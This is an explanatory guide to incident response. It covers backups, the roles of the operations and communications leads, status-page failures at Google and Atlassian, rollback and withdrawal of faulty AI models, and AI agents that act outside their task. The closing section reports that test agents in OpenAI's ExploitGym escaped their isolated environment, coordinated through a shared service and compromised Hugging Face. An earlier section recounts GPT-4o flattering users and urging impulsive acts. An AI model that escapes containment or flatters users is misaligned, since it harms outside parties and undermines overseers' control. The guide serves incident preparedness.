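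Restoring a backup or a standard system image can let the attacker back in, because the backup may include the attacker's changes and the image may contain the same weakness the attacker used. Perry and colleagues advise working out when the intrusion began and restoring a backup made before then. If nobody noticed the intrusion for months, the company may have overwritten its last clean backup, in which case engineers will have to repair the data itself. They should keep any contaminated backups separately for analysis, or destroy them.

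The order of the repairs matters too. If an attacker controlled the server that sets up the company's laptops, engineers must rebuild that server before the laptops, or it may compromise them again. They should usually reinstall an infected machine from scratch rather than just delete the malicious programs they have found, because they may have missed others. The company also needs to replace stolen passwords and keys, starting with those of administrators and of accounts it knows the attacker has used.

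### Checks for the operations lead

The operations lead can prevent many of these failures by asking five questions before a change. If the team has rehearsed the mitigation, the written instructions can contain most of the answers, and the check takes seconds. For an improvised action, the lead should spend a minute or two on the questions, unless the harm is growing as fast as Knight's losses did. In that case, the lead should disconnect the system first and ask about everything else afterwards.

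1. **Can the team undo the action?** If not, the lead should look for one that it can undo, or try the change on a single machine. An irreversible action needs the commander's explicit approval.
2. **What could it spread?** The lead should name the healthy parts of the system that the change will touch, and ask what happens there if the team's theory is wrong. If an intruder may be present, the lead should also ask what the action would reveal.
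3. **Is the evidence safe?** Someone should save whatever the action will erase, or the lead should decide openly to lose it and record why.
4. **What result does the team expect, and by when?** "Errors on this server should halve within five minutes" is specific enough to test. If that does not happen, the team undoes the change, unless it has a good reason to keep it.
5. **What must the team know before normal operation resumes?** The answer belongs in the incident document's exit criteria. Any temporary measure also needs an owner and a date for its removal, which NIST's examples put at anything from a few hours to two weeks.

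## The communications lead: one source of information for everyone affected

The operations lead can work through these checks only if people stop asking when the service will be back. If, for example, 20 managers and support staff each asked once an hour and each answer took two minutes, the lead would spend 40 minutes of every hour answering. PagerDuty's *When incident response requires business response, who should you notify?* describes how executives interrupt responders for progress reports, but accepts that executives need the information.

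The communications lead takes these questions instead, which Crume and colleagues say lets the operations lead concentrate on the repair. Under GitLab's *Incident Manager Onboarding*, staff draft public updates in a chat thread rather than on the repair call. The incident manager, GitLab's name for the commander, sends vice presidents' questions to chat or to a separate call.

### Why one person does it

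When several engineers answer questions, they tend to contradict each other, because each knows a different part of the problem and their knowledge goes out of date at different times. PostHog's *Communication templates for incidents* therefore puts one person in charge of a "single source of truth". Colleagues who need to answer a question repeat the latest update or ask that person.

Making one person responsible for updates also prevents silence. Google warns that people assume nobody is working on a problem until the company acknowledges it. Engineers busy with a repair easily forget this because they can see how hard everyone is working. A communications lead posts updates on time, even when the only news is that the last attempt failed.

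The lead still has to learn what is happening without interrupting the responders. They can get most of this from the incident document and the responders' channel, and save their questions for the commander's regular reviews. In a large incident, the lead may need helpers, but one person should check that their messages agree.

### From the first notice to the last

The first notice should tell users what is failing, where and since when, and when they will hear more. It does not need to give the cause. Eighteen minutes after the Google Kubernetes Engine outage was declared, a support engineer told users that they could not create clusters in a European region. The team did not have a plausible cause until two and a half hours later. *Comms lead role*, a checklist from the UK government's cloud platform team, reduces this step to opening the status page, picking a template such as "possible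 issue being investigated", and filling in the details.

Companies without such a routine can be very slow to notify the public. On October 20, 2026, part of Google's London cloud region lost power. According to Google Cloud (2026), servers went down at 7:00 a.m. local time and monitoring alerted engineers at 7:04. The first public notice appeared at 9:35, more than an hour after power had returned to the server halls.

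After the first notice, the lead posts at a fixed interval. GitLab's *How to Perform CMOC Duties*, a guide for its on-call communications managers, bases the interval on the incident's severity and how far the response has progressed.

| Stage | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cause identified | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
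| Monitoring the repair | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |

A ten-minute interval is demanding because a severe incident that takes three hours to repair needs about 18 updates, many with little news. A longer interval is acceptable if users know what it is. After a fire cut network capacity in Delhi in June 2026, Google posted about once a day at first and later every few days, each time giving the date of the next update. Repairs took more than two weeks, so hourly posts would have been useless.

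Each update should cover the impact, what engineers are doing, any workaround, and the time of the next update. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Three cloud providers, three outages* praises Google Cloud for using the same headings in every post during an earlier fire, which let returning readers find what had changed.

The workaround is often the most useful part of an update, but the lead should check it with the operations lead, because thousands of customers may follow it at once. In the London outage, Google offered no workaround until 10:24, when it suggested that customers move their work to another zone (a separate part of the same region) or to another region. The other London zones were already short of capacity, so some customers' attempts to switch to them failed. Recommending only other regions would have been safer.

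Some updates will turn out to be wrong. From 10:24, Google stated in its notices that the outage did not affect Looker Studio, a reporting tool. At 12:12 Google removed the sentence without comment, and its final report listed Looker Studio among the affected services. Customers who had read the earlier notice had no reason to check again. A correction should be a new, dated post that identifies the statement it replaces.

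The communications lead sends a closing notice so that people know they can stop waiting. Without it, as Google warns, they will assume that the incident is still going on, and colleagues may keep standing by to help. The notice should give the time of recovery, list any remaining problems, and say when the company will publish its review. It was reasonable for Google to close the London incident at 3:03 p.m., when a small number of customers still had problems, because it asked those customers to contact support.

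### A good update and a bad one

Suppose a file storage service starts rejecting uploads in Europe at 14:05. Twenty minutes later, the communications lead could post this:

> **14:25 UTC: Uploads failing in Europe.** Since 14:05, about a third of file uploads from Europe have failed. You can still open and edit files already in your account. We are moving European uploads to another datacenter. If an upload fails, please keep your copy of the file and try again after our next update. We don't yet know when uploads will work normally. We will post again by 14:45 UTC.

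A worse update about the same outage might read:

> A small number of users may have degraded performance because of a problem with a third-party provider. No data has been lost, and we expect to fix this shortly. We apologise for any inconvenience.

A user whose upload has failed cannot tell from the second message whether it describes their problem, because "degraded performance" could mean many things. The company has not confirmed that few users are affected, that the supplier is to blame, or that all data is safe. Users also don't know when to check back, because the message only says "shortly". PostHog similarly prefers "Dashboards might not update" to a warning about "degraded query latency", and advises against the stock apology.

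The good update does not include a cause. The company admits that it cannot predict the recovery, but users can still decide what to do for the next 20 minutes.

### Four audiences

The same facts matter to people for different reasons. During the 2015 storage incident, Google's communications lead reported to four audiences. The table lists what each audience needed and a suggested way to reach them.

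| Audience | What it needed | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | The extent of the problem, and assurance that someone was dealing with it | A short email at fixed times |
| Teams that depended on the storage | When it would be fully available again | An internal channel and the incident document |
| All external customers | Early warning of a problem with disks in that region | The status page, and email or social media |
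| Customers with open support tickets | Details of their own problem, workarounds and likely timing | Replies from support staff |

Leaders rarely need the names of failed components, but a dependent team may need them to decide whether to switch to a backup. Customers who have opened support tickets need the most individual attention, but the communications lead cannot write every reply, so they give support staff approved wording and instructions. GitLab's *Incident Roles* describes this as translating technical updates into something support staff can use, such as a tag for all related tickets.

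The details can differ between audiences, but the facts and the timing should not. Microsoft's *Understand where to go and what to expect during an incident* promises all affected customers the same updates at the same time, whatever their size or support plan. Microsoft's account managers have to wait for these updates too. This prevents large customers from getting recovery estimates that small ones don't.

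Responders also need information from the people affected. In PagerDuty's *Customer Liaison*, the person who informs customers also represents them to the commander. The Google Home team had nobody in this role. On the weekend of the worst errors, customers complained by phone, on Twitter and on Reddit, but the support team did not raise the bug to the highest priority until Sunday.

### When to split the role, and who approves

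One person can serve all four audiences in a small incident. Internal and external communications need separate leads when external updates come due while the lead is still briefing executives or calling in other teams, or when the two jobs need different skills. Atlassian lets its incident manager appoint a communications manager for each.

Google's Kubernetes team split the communications role about two and a half hours into the outage. Rohit, from customer support, continued to inform users, and an engineer named Herais became communications lead within the company. Herais immediately emailed several prearranged lists to ask for experts. One of those who answered, a security engineer, found the first real clue. By the end, 41 people had written in the chat channel, so keeping them informed was a full-time job.

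At PagerDuty, the customer liaison drafts public statements and posts them once the commander approves. The commander knows the state of the repair and can catch mistakes, but may delay the post when busy. In GitLab's *Support Incident Response Framework*, the communications manager approves statements instead, and agrees on the content with the incident manager. GitLab recommends introducing a draft with "I'm going to post", so that the others only need to correct it. GitLab's approach seems better for routine updates, where delay is usually worse than clumsy wording.

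Statements that could do lasting damage need more review. Google's teams ask the public relations department for guidance on blog posts and press releases, and decide in advance who will approve them. At night, this works only if the approver is on duty. A member of PagerDuty's communications team describes being on call alongside the engineers.

### Speaking before the facts are certain

PagerDuty's *External communication guidelines* point out that some incident calls start with a false alarm or a fault that soon disappears, and announcing each of these would worry customers needlessly. The guidelines recommend agreeing in advance on criteria for announcing an incident publicly.

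Careful wording makes an early notice less risky. "We are investigating reports of failed uploads" is true even if the reports turn out to be wrong. A company should normally post such a notice as soon as it confirms that customers are affected, and earlier if customers are already complaining. Those customers know something is wrong, and without a notice they spend time looking for the fault in their own systems.

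Naming a cause is riskier. For an hour and a half, the Kubernetes engineers blamed Docker Hub for a problem caused by Google's own corrupt file. If Google had announced that theory, it would have publicly blamed another company for Google's mistake. Microsoft generally keeps speculation out of its customer updates. Users can do without the cause, since they mostly want to know what works and when the rest will be fixed.

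A company sometimes has to disclose a suspected cause before confirming it. After a suspected break-in, for example, users may need to change their passwords before anyone can prove what happened. The company should then tell them what to do and describe the evidence as preliminary. If it suspects that a supplier caused the problem, it can usually describe the symptom and wait for confirmation before naming the supplier.

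Legal review creates a similar conflict. If an update is due every 10 minutes and a lawyer needs 15 to approve it, every update will be late. The practical solution is for lawyers to approve templates in advance and let the communications lead fill in symptoms, times and workarounds without further review. A lawyer on call then needs to review only new kinds of statement, such as claims about lost data, blame or compensation. The company can post confirmed facts while it waits for approval of the rest.

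### Google Cloud on June 12, 2025

Preparation fails if the outage also disables the status page. On the morning of June 12, 2025, Google changed a policy used to check requests to its cloud services. The new entry contained blank fields, which crashed the program that checks requests around the world. According to Google's report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began because the outage had also taken down the system behind its status page. Some customers had no warning from their own monitoring either, because it ran on Google Cloud and failed as well.

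The timestamps are consistent with Google's estimate. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of all the updates, lists the first one at 11:46 a.m. Pacific time. Google's preliminary report puts the start of the incident at 10:49, so the delay was 57 minutes. Ventrata, a customer whose checkout and payment services depended on Google Cloud, had warned its own users at 11:27.

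Google's first notice was also out of date. Google wrote that its engineers were still investigating, but according to its final report, they had found the cause within 10 minutes and finished distributing the repair within 40 minutes. It was 12:41 before Google told the public that it knew the cause. The broken page explains why customers heard nothing for an hour, but not why they then waited almost another hour to learn this.

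Google did better once the updates began. It posted 13 before the closing notice, about one every half hour, and each gave a time for the next. Three were late, by 16 minutes at most. Its statements about recovery were less reliable. At 12:30 Google announced that every location except one had fully recovered. Eleven minutes later it said that only the underlying system had recovered, and that customers still had trouble with individual products. At 2:00 p.m. it expected the recovery to take less than an hour. Most products were working by then, but the last, a service that runs AI models, did not recover until 6:18.

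Google promised to keep its communication systems running during future outages and to inform customers faster. The delays below, measured from the start of the harm to the first public notice, suggest that a more reliable status page would solve only part of the problem. The figure for Microsoft's Azure cloud comes from the company's preliminary review, which a reader quoted in tartieret's *Azure outage* (2025), a Hacker News discussion.

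| Incident | Delay before the first public notice |
|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | 33 minutes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 57 minutes |
| Google's Gemini models for cloud customers, February 2026 | 3 hours 35 minutes |
| Google Cloud in London, October 2026 | 2 hours 35 minutes |

The Gemini notice appeared more than an hour and a half after the fault had ended. Four incidents are too few to rank the companies, and affected customers may have received private messages sooner. After the London outage, however, Google decided to build a system that automatically turns alerts into notices for failures at a single location. This suggests that the delay came from deciding on and writing the notices. Automatic notices will include some false alarms, but that is acceptable for failures as serious as an entire datacenter not responding.

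A company should host its status page on systems that do not depend on its own product. An externally hosted page can still fail, as Cloudflare's did during its outage in November 2025. The communications lead therefore needs a second channel, such as email or social media, and should tell customers about it in advance.

### Atlassian's deleted sites

In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes software for planning and documenting work, had a working status page but had lost many of its customers' addresses. Engineers had meant to remove an old app from customers' sites, but the team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites, and the deletion tool accepted them without a warning (Atlassian, 2022). Between 7:38 and 8:01 UTC on April 5, a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

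The length of the delay depends on the type of message:

| Message | Time after the deletions began |
|---|---|
| First notice on the status page | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| First tweet about the incident | 41 hours |
| Email to affected customers from a co-chief executive | 66 hours |
| Detailed public explanation | 7 days |

The script had deleted the names and addresses of the sites' administrators, and many of the remaining billing and technical contacts were out of date. Customers could not easily contact Atlassian either, because the support form required a login and the address of a working site. Some had also lost Opsgenie and Statuspage, the Atlassian products that companies use to alert their engineers and inform their users. Atlassian took days to rebuild a reliable contact list from bills, old support tickets and backups.

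Atlassian did not need the lost addresses to post a tweet. It says it delayed public statements because it wanted to reach affected customers directly first and was waiting until it could estimate the recovery time. It now thinks it should have spoken publicly much earlier and said what it did not know. According to the review, Atlassian recognised at the beginning that restoring the sites would take several days. If it had told customers this on April 5, administrators could have set up temporary replacements instead of waiting, even though the sites would not have been restored any sooner.

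Atlassian's public count of affected customers was wrong too. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) reports that on April 12 Atlassian put the number at about 400. It reached this estimate by leaving out its own sites and adjusting for the many inactive, free and small accounts. It published the figure of 775 only in the review, after it had restored every site. Most affected users belonged to the original 400, but the owner of a small account might reasonably have concluded that Atlassian had forgotten them.

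The review contains a similar mistake about data. Atlassian regrets not repeating more often that no data was lost, but elsewhere it reports that customers could lose up to five minutes of data, and that it first restored 57 of them to an even earlier point. The support team's original wording, that it expected "minimal data loss", was more accurate.

Atlassian planned to back up contact details outside its products and to let customers reach support without a working site. It also planned to revise its communications playbook, arrange a backup for every role around the clock, and check every three months that everything was ready. Future updates would give the percentage of sites restored, the expected data loss, and how confident the company was in each estimate.

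## Faults in deployed AI models: rollback, restriction and withdrawal

An AI model runs on the same kinds of servers, networks and databases as any other online product, so the same roles and mitigations work when one of those breaks. But a model can also start giving worse answers while all of them are working, and the team then has to decide what to undo without an error message.

### Ordinary failures in AI services

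*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 for services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models. The researchers studied detection and repair times across a broad set of incidents, and read a smaller set of serious ones closely to classify causes and mitigations. Company policy kept them from publishing the exact counts.

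In 49.8% of the serious incidents, the main symptom was a slow or failing service. Another 35.7% were failures to customise a model, or to deploy one or the resources it needed. The remaining 14.5% involved bad output, either poor answers or a content filter that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

| How the harm ended | Share of serious incidents |
|---|---|
| Ad hoc fix | 22.4% |
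| The service recovered by itself | 19.7% |
| Rollback | 15.2% |
| Configuration fix | 13.0% |
| Infrastructure fix, such as more capacity or a restart | 12.1% |
| Fix by a customer or partner | 10.0% |
| Code fix | 7.6% |

Bugs in code caused only 21.5% of these incidents, so engineers often ended the harm without repairing the code, as they did in Microsoft Teams. Some of the fixes labelled ad hoc were also generic mitigations. In one case, engineers blocked a malicious user who had got around the limit on request size.

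Detection was much worse for AI services than for Microsoft's other cloud services. People, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, against 13.7% elsewhere, and 11.0% of alarms were false, against 3.8%. Mitigation took 72% longer on average, though Chen and colleagues also give a ratio of 1.83, which does not match their averages. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so immature monitoring probably explains some of the gap. The data end in February 2024, and monitoring may have improved since.

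### When the model's behaviour is the fault

When a model gives bad advice, most monitoring systems record a success because the response arrives quickly and is well formed, whereas a crashed server returns an error that software can count. According to Chen and colleagues, unexpected output can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a bug or a customer's misuse of the service.

Output also varies from run to run, so one bad answer is weak evidence of a fault. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of test questions right, and a fault affects 0.8% of requests and spoils half of the correct answers among them. Accuracy falls from 80% to about 79.7%. A company would need about 250,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this drop from luck at the usual 5% significance threshold. If the fault affected 16% of requests, accuracy would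 fall to 73.6%, and about 700 answers from each period would be enough. Asking both versions the same questions reduces these numbers, but a small fault is still hard to detect.

Adding more questions to a test does not help if the test measures the wrong thing. For example, a model that flatters people may get better ratings, so a company that tracks only user satisfaction would mistake the fault for an improvement.

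User complaints tend to arrive before measurements reveal a fault. They are also ambiguous, because some users are always unhappy with a model. The communications lead can help detect faults by staying in contact with customer support. It helps if support staff ask for the exact prompt, the time and the product, so that engineers can compare these details with recent changes.

Even a correct decision to withdraw a version can hurt people. Customers design prompts and software around one version's behavior, and the replacement may format its answers differently or refuse a task the old version performed. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, warn that in some industries a sudden shutdown could cost lives.

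### Model equivalents of the generic mitigations

*Deployment corrections*, by O'Brien and colleagues, was an early attempt to list what developers can do once a model is in use. The paper focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but most of its tools also suit lesser faults. Developers can restrict who uses the model, how often they use it, what it can do and what they may use it for, with shutdown as the last resort. They can also combine these tools, for example by removing a feature for everyone except approved customers.

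Under the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), responders contain an incident before they analyze its root cause, as in Google's procedure for outages. To contain it, they switch off tools or return to a prior model, restrict risky features, limit or block malicious inputs, and add temporary safeguards such as stricter filters or human review.

The table below combines the two lists with the mitigations for ordinary systems. The speeds are rough estimates, though OpenAI's experience in April 2025 supports the first two.

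| Action | Ordinary equivalent | Likely speed | Main side effects | What must be ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model) | Rollback | Hours to a day | Users lose the update's improvements, and old faults return | The old version, tested with current software, and servers to run it |
| Change the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation) | Configuration change | Minutes to hours | May alter unrelated behaviour, and may only partly work | Earlier prompts on file, and a quick set of tests |
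| Filter inputs or outputs | Isolating a bad input | Minutes for a simple rule, days for a trained filter | Blocks some harmless text and misses reworded harmful text | A filter that engineers can adjust without a new release |
| Switch off a tool, such as web browsing | Switching off a feature | Minutes | Tasks that need the tool fail | A separate switch for each tool |
| Send requests to a fallback model | Drain | Minutes to hours | Weaker or differently formatted answers | Spare capacity, and customers who have tested the fallback |
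| Limit users or request rates | Shedding load | Minutes | Innocent users have to wait or lose access | Reliable identification of users, and a list of essential customers |
| Withdraw the model | Switching off the whole product | Minutes to hours | Everything built on the model stops | Authority, contracts that allow it, and customers' own backups |

Adding capacity has no equivalent here, because more servers would only produce more of the same bad answers.

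A team should prefer an action that matches what it knows about the fault. If bad answers appear only when the model browses the web, the team can switch off browsing without affecting people who don't use it. If the team knows only that the trouble began with last week's update, returning to the earlier checkpoint is the better choice. Some restrictions are more disruptive than they sound. For example, reducing the amount of text a model can take in breaks every application that sends prompts longer than the new limit.

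Further training is usually too slow for an emergency, and it may not remove the danger. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not remove its ability to produce them. A filter or a list of approved users can reduce the risk while engineers work on a lasting fix.

Withdrawal is easiest soon after launch. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it made things up. Few customers had built anything on either model. For established models, O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts allow the developer to restrict access and require important customers to keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. When the developer shuts down a model, it should contact safety-critical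 customers first.

There is still little guidance on faults that involve no attacker. The Coalition's framework lists bias and declining accuracy as incidents, but mainly covers security. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from a NIST workshop in May, separates attacks on AI from misuse and malfunction, and classes flattery that encourages delusions as a malfunction. NIST was then still planning its recommendations for misuse and malfunction. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts ranked incident response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective areas for further work in AI security.

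### Why a developer cannot recall released weights

All of these actions depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Some developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without contacting the developer. The developer can take down the download page, warn users and publish a corrected version, but none of this changes existing copies. The system prompt and most filters are separate from the weights, so whoever hosts a copy can leave them out.

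O'Brien and colleagues therefore exclude openly released models from their framework. The same problem arises if someone steals or leaks the weights. Most large deployments run in cloud companies' data centres, so those companies may be able to stop hosting a dangerous model, but they cannot shut down a copy on a private machine. If a business partner holds the weights under contract, the developer can require the partner to withdraw the model.

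Permanent publication benefits users because nobody can take away a version their work depends on. But the developer cannot undo the release, and so must first do the testing that other developers can partly leave until afterwards.

### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

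OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday was sure something was wrong. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, which it says reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

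OpenAI gives no clock times, but a 24-hour rollback that began on Monday must have ended on Tuesday. The prompt change gave users some relief roughly 24 to 48 hours before the rollback was complete. It was worth trying, because even if it had delayed the 24-hour rollback by an hour, a chance of success of just over 4% would have justified it, ignoring side effects. OpenAI did not publish a measurement of how much it helped.

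OpenAI did not need to settle the cause before restoring the old model, because doing so made sense under both proposed explanations. An employee, Aidan McLaughlin, initially blamed the system prompt in use at launch. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, found that this prompt had included an instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference". OpenAI later blamed training. The update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

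Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it now regrets. The testers' doubts were too vague to identify a fault, but they were a good reason to release the update more slowly and have the old version ready to restore.

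### Three overlapping faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's Claude models became less reliable in late summer 2025, although nobody had updated them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to the systems that run the models.

The longest fault began on August 5, when 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for much longer texts. On August 29 engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users fared much worse than average.

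On August 25, a wrong setting on some servers began to corrupt answers. Replies to English questions could contain Thai characters, and code could contain obvious errors. Anthropic rolled back the setting on September 2.

The third fault came from new code for choosing each next word, deployed on August 25 or 26 (Anthropic gives both dates). The code exposed a bug in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular chip, and the system sometimes discarded the most likely word as a result. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Anthropic rolled back the new code for one model on September 4 and for another on September 12. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the fault there.

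Diagnosis was slow for several reasons:

- The first complaints looked like the usual variation in user feedback.
- Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.
- The faults had different symptoms and frequencies on different platforms, so the reports did not point to a single cause.
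- The compiler bug came and went depending on unrelated conditions, including whether debugging tools were on.

The privacy rules protect users, and relaxing them in every incident would do more harm than good. A better way to prepare is to make it easy for users to submit bad answers voluntarily, which Anthropic asks its users to do.

Anthropic might have reduced the harm sooner, without first finding the cause. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but nobody connected the two at first. Reversing that change would probably have brought the affected share back towards 0.8%, even with the original fault still present. As in Cloudflare's outage, comparing recent changes with the time of the first complaints might have been more useful than a theory about the cause.

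Anthropic deployed the routing repair on September 4 but did not finish distributing it to its own platform and Google's until September 16, and to Amazon's until September 18. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a record of its status updates, the company announced on September 12 that it had mitigated every fault it had found, but kept the incident open until September 17. That caution was reasonable, because an intermittent fault can go unseen for a few hours without being fixed.

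### Claude Code, March and April 2026

After those faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems, but users still noticed the next decline first. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes three more problems, this time in the products built around the model.

| Change | Effect | Time until reversal or repair |
|---|---|---|
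| March 4: less reasoning by default, to reduce delays | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 34 days |
| March 26: faulty code for clearing old reasoning from idle sessions | Claude repeated itself and seemed forgetful | 15 days |
| April 16: a system prompt line limiting the length of replies | Worse programming | 4 days |

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first. Many employees used a different version of the product from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the March 26 bug in most of their sessions. Confirming the cause of that bug took more than a week.

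The third problem shows the risk in changing a system prompt. Anthropic had tested the new line for several weeks without finding any harm. Engineers found a 3% drop on one test only after they removed lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, and they then took the line out. A prompt written late on a Sunday night gets far less testing. The team should restore an earlier prompt if one would work. A new prompt may still be the right emergency measure, but the team should treat it as temporary and test it properly the next day.

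Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to gradually release any change that might reduce quality. It also wants more employees to use the public version. This takes little effort and would have addressed one clear reason for the delay, but it cannot replace outside reports, because employees use the product for only some of the things customers use it for.

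### Specialists and the authority to withdraw a model

The operations lead needs engineers who know the systems that run the model, because all of Claude's faults in 2025 were in those systems. After an update like OpenAI's, an expert on the latest round of training is just as important. The lead also needs an evaluation specialist who can quickly write a test that separates good versions from bad ones, and a product engineer who knows the system prompt and the surrounding software. Someone with permission to read users' conversations should be on call. If the fault concerns health or biology, the team may need an outside expert to judge how dangerous the answers are.

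The Coalition for Secure AI makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline. An AI engineer carries out the order, the legal department advises, and the communications team is informed. This is a sensible default because the commander is already following both the harm and the options. O'Brien and colleagues let each developer decide how to divide authority. In one of their hypothetical cases, the head of the security team shuts down a model at five in the morning under a written plan while the chief executive is asleep.

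The authority to approve an action can reasonably depend on how much disruption the action would cause. The operations lead could restore yesterday's prompt or switch off a tool under standing instructions. The commander would approve a rollback or a restriction on all users. The commander should consult executives and lawyers before a full withdrawal if there is time, but should have written permission to act without them when people are in danger. Otherwise, looking for someone to approve the withdrawal may delay it when the harm is greatest.

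Other industries give this authority to more people. Toyota let any production line worker stop the line, and Amazon lets customer support agents pull a defective product from sale. An AI company could let any expert tester halt the release of an update. A false alarm would delay the update, but pulling an established model by mistake could break thousands of applications, so the decision to pull one should stay with a few people.

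Some restrictions can be automatic. In the same invented case, when users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory, the service cuts most of them off. Such a rule might catch garbled output, but it would probably have missed OpenAI's flattering update, which users in the trial seemed to like. A person therefore also needs the power to act when every measurement looks good.

The commander also decides when the model or update may return. O'Brien and colleagues advise exempting emergencies from contractual promises about availability, so that the developer is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model. The Coalition wants engineers to check performance, safety and legal compliance before the return. After a fault in behaviour, those checks should include a new test that the faulty version fails, because it passed the old tests.

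## Incidents in which AI agents act outside their task

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it run programs, send messages or use accounts, so it can do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does harm only if somebody follows it. When an agent strays from its task, the company running it can switch it off, which isn't possible with a human intruder. But unlike a broken server, the agent may look for a way around any access the responders block.

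### What counts as a control incident

On October 16, 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for such cases. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines the term "SI control incident". SI stands for "super intelligence", which federal agencies must now write instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

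An event is a control incident if it meets three conditions:

- one or more agents take significant actions
- nobody instructed them to take those actions
- the actions break limits, explicit or implicit, that the operator set to define the task or to keep people in control

A control incident can happen in training, testing or ordinary use, and it doesn't have to affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not.

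In a control incident, an AI system is the source of the harm, whereas in an ordinary intrusion a computer system or its data is the target. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network. An agent can also cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or moving machinery without permission.

The agencies exclude agents that an attacker has tricked, for instance by hiding commands in a web page the agent reads. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls this a blind spot in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. The exclusion makes sense when a company is deciding what to repair, because a tricked agent and one that strayed on its own need different remedies. It doesn't help in the first hour, when responders cannot yet tell the two apart and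 should stop the agent either way.

### OpenAI's decisions in June and July 2026

The best-documented control incident began during tests of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The tests, called ExploitGym, ran in an environment meant to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Agents could install software through a shared internal service, which they misused to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

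Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, also took part. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

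The technical report that OpenAI published in August contains a record of what its staff decided.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to ExploitGym agents that are using the shared service as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
| July 5, 19:50 | The service has failed under heavy use. Responders find signs that agents control it and open a security incident. They take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials. |
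| July 6, 01:16 | A rebuilt service comes online. |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resume. |
| July 8, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring tool raises an alert about unusual activity. |
| July 19, 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs. |

OpenAI wrote this account itself. METR's investigation did not cover the company's response, so nobody outside has published a check of these decisions.

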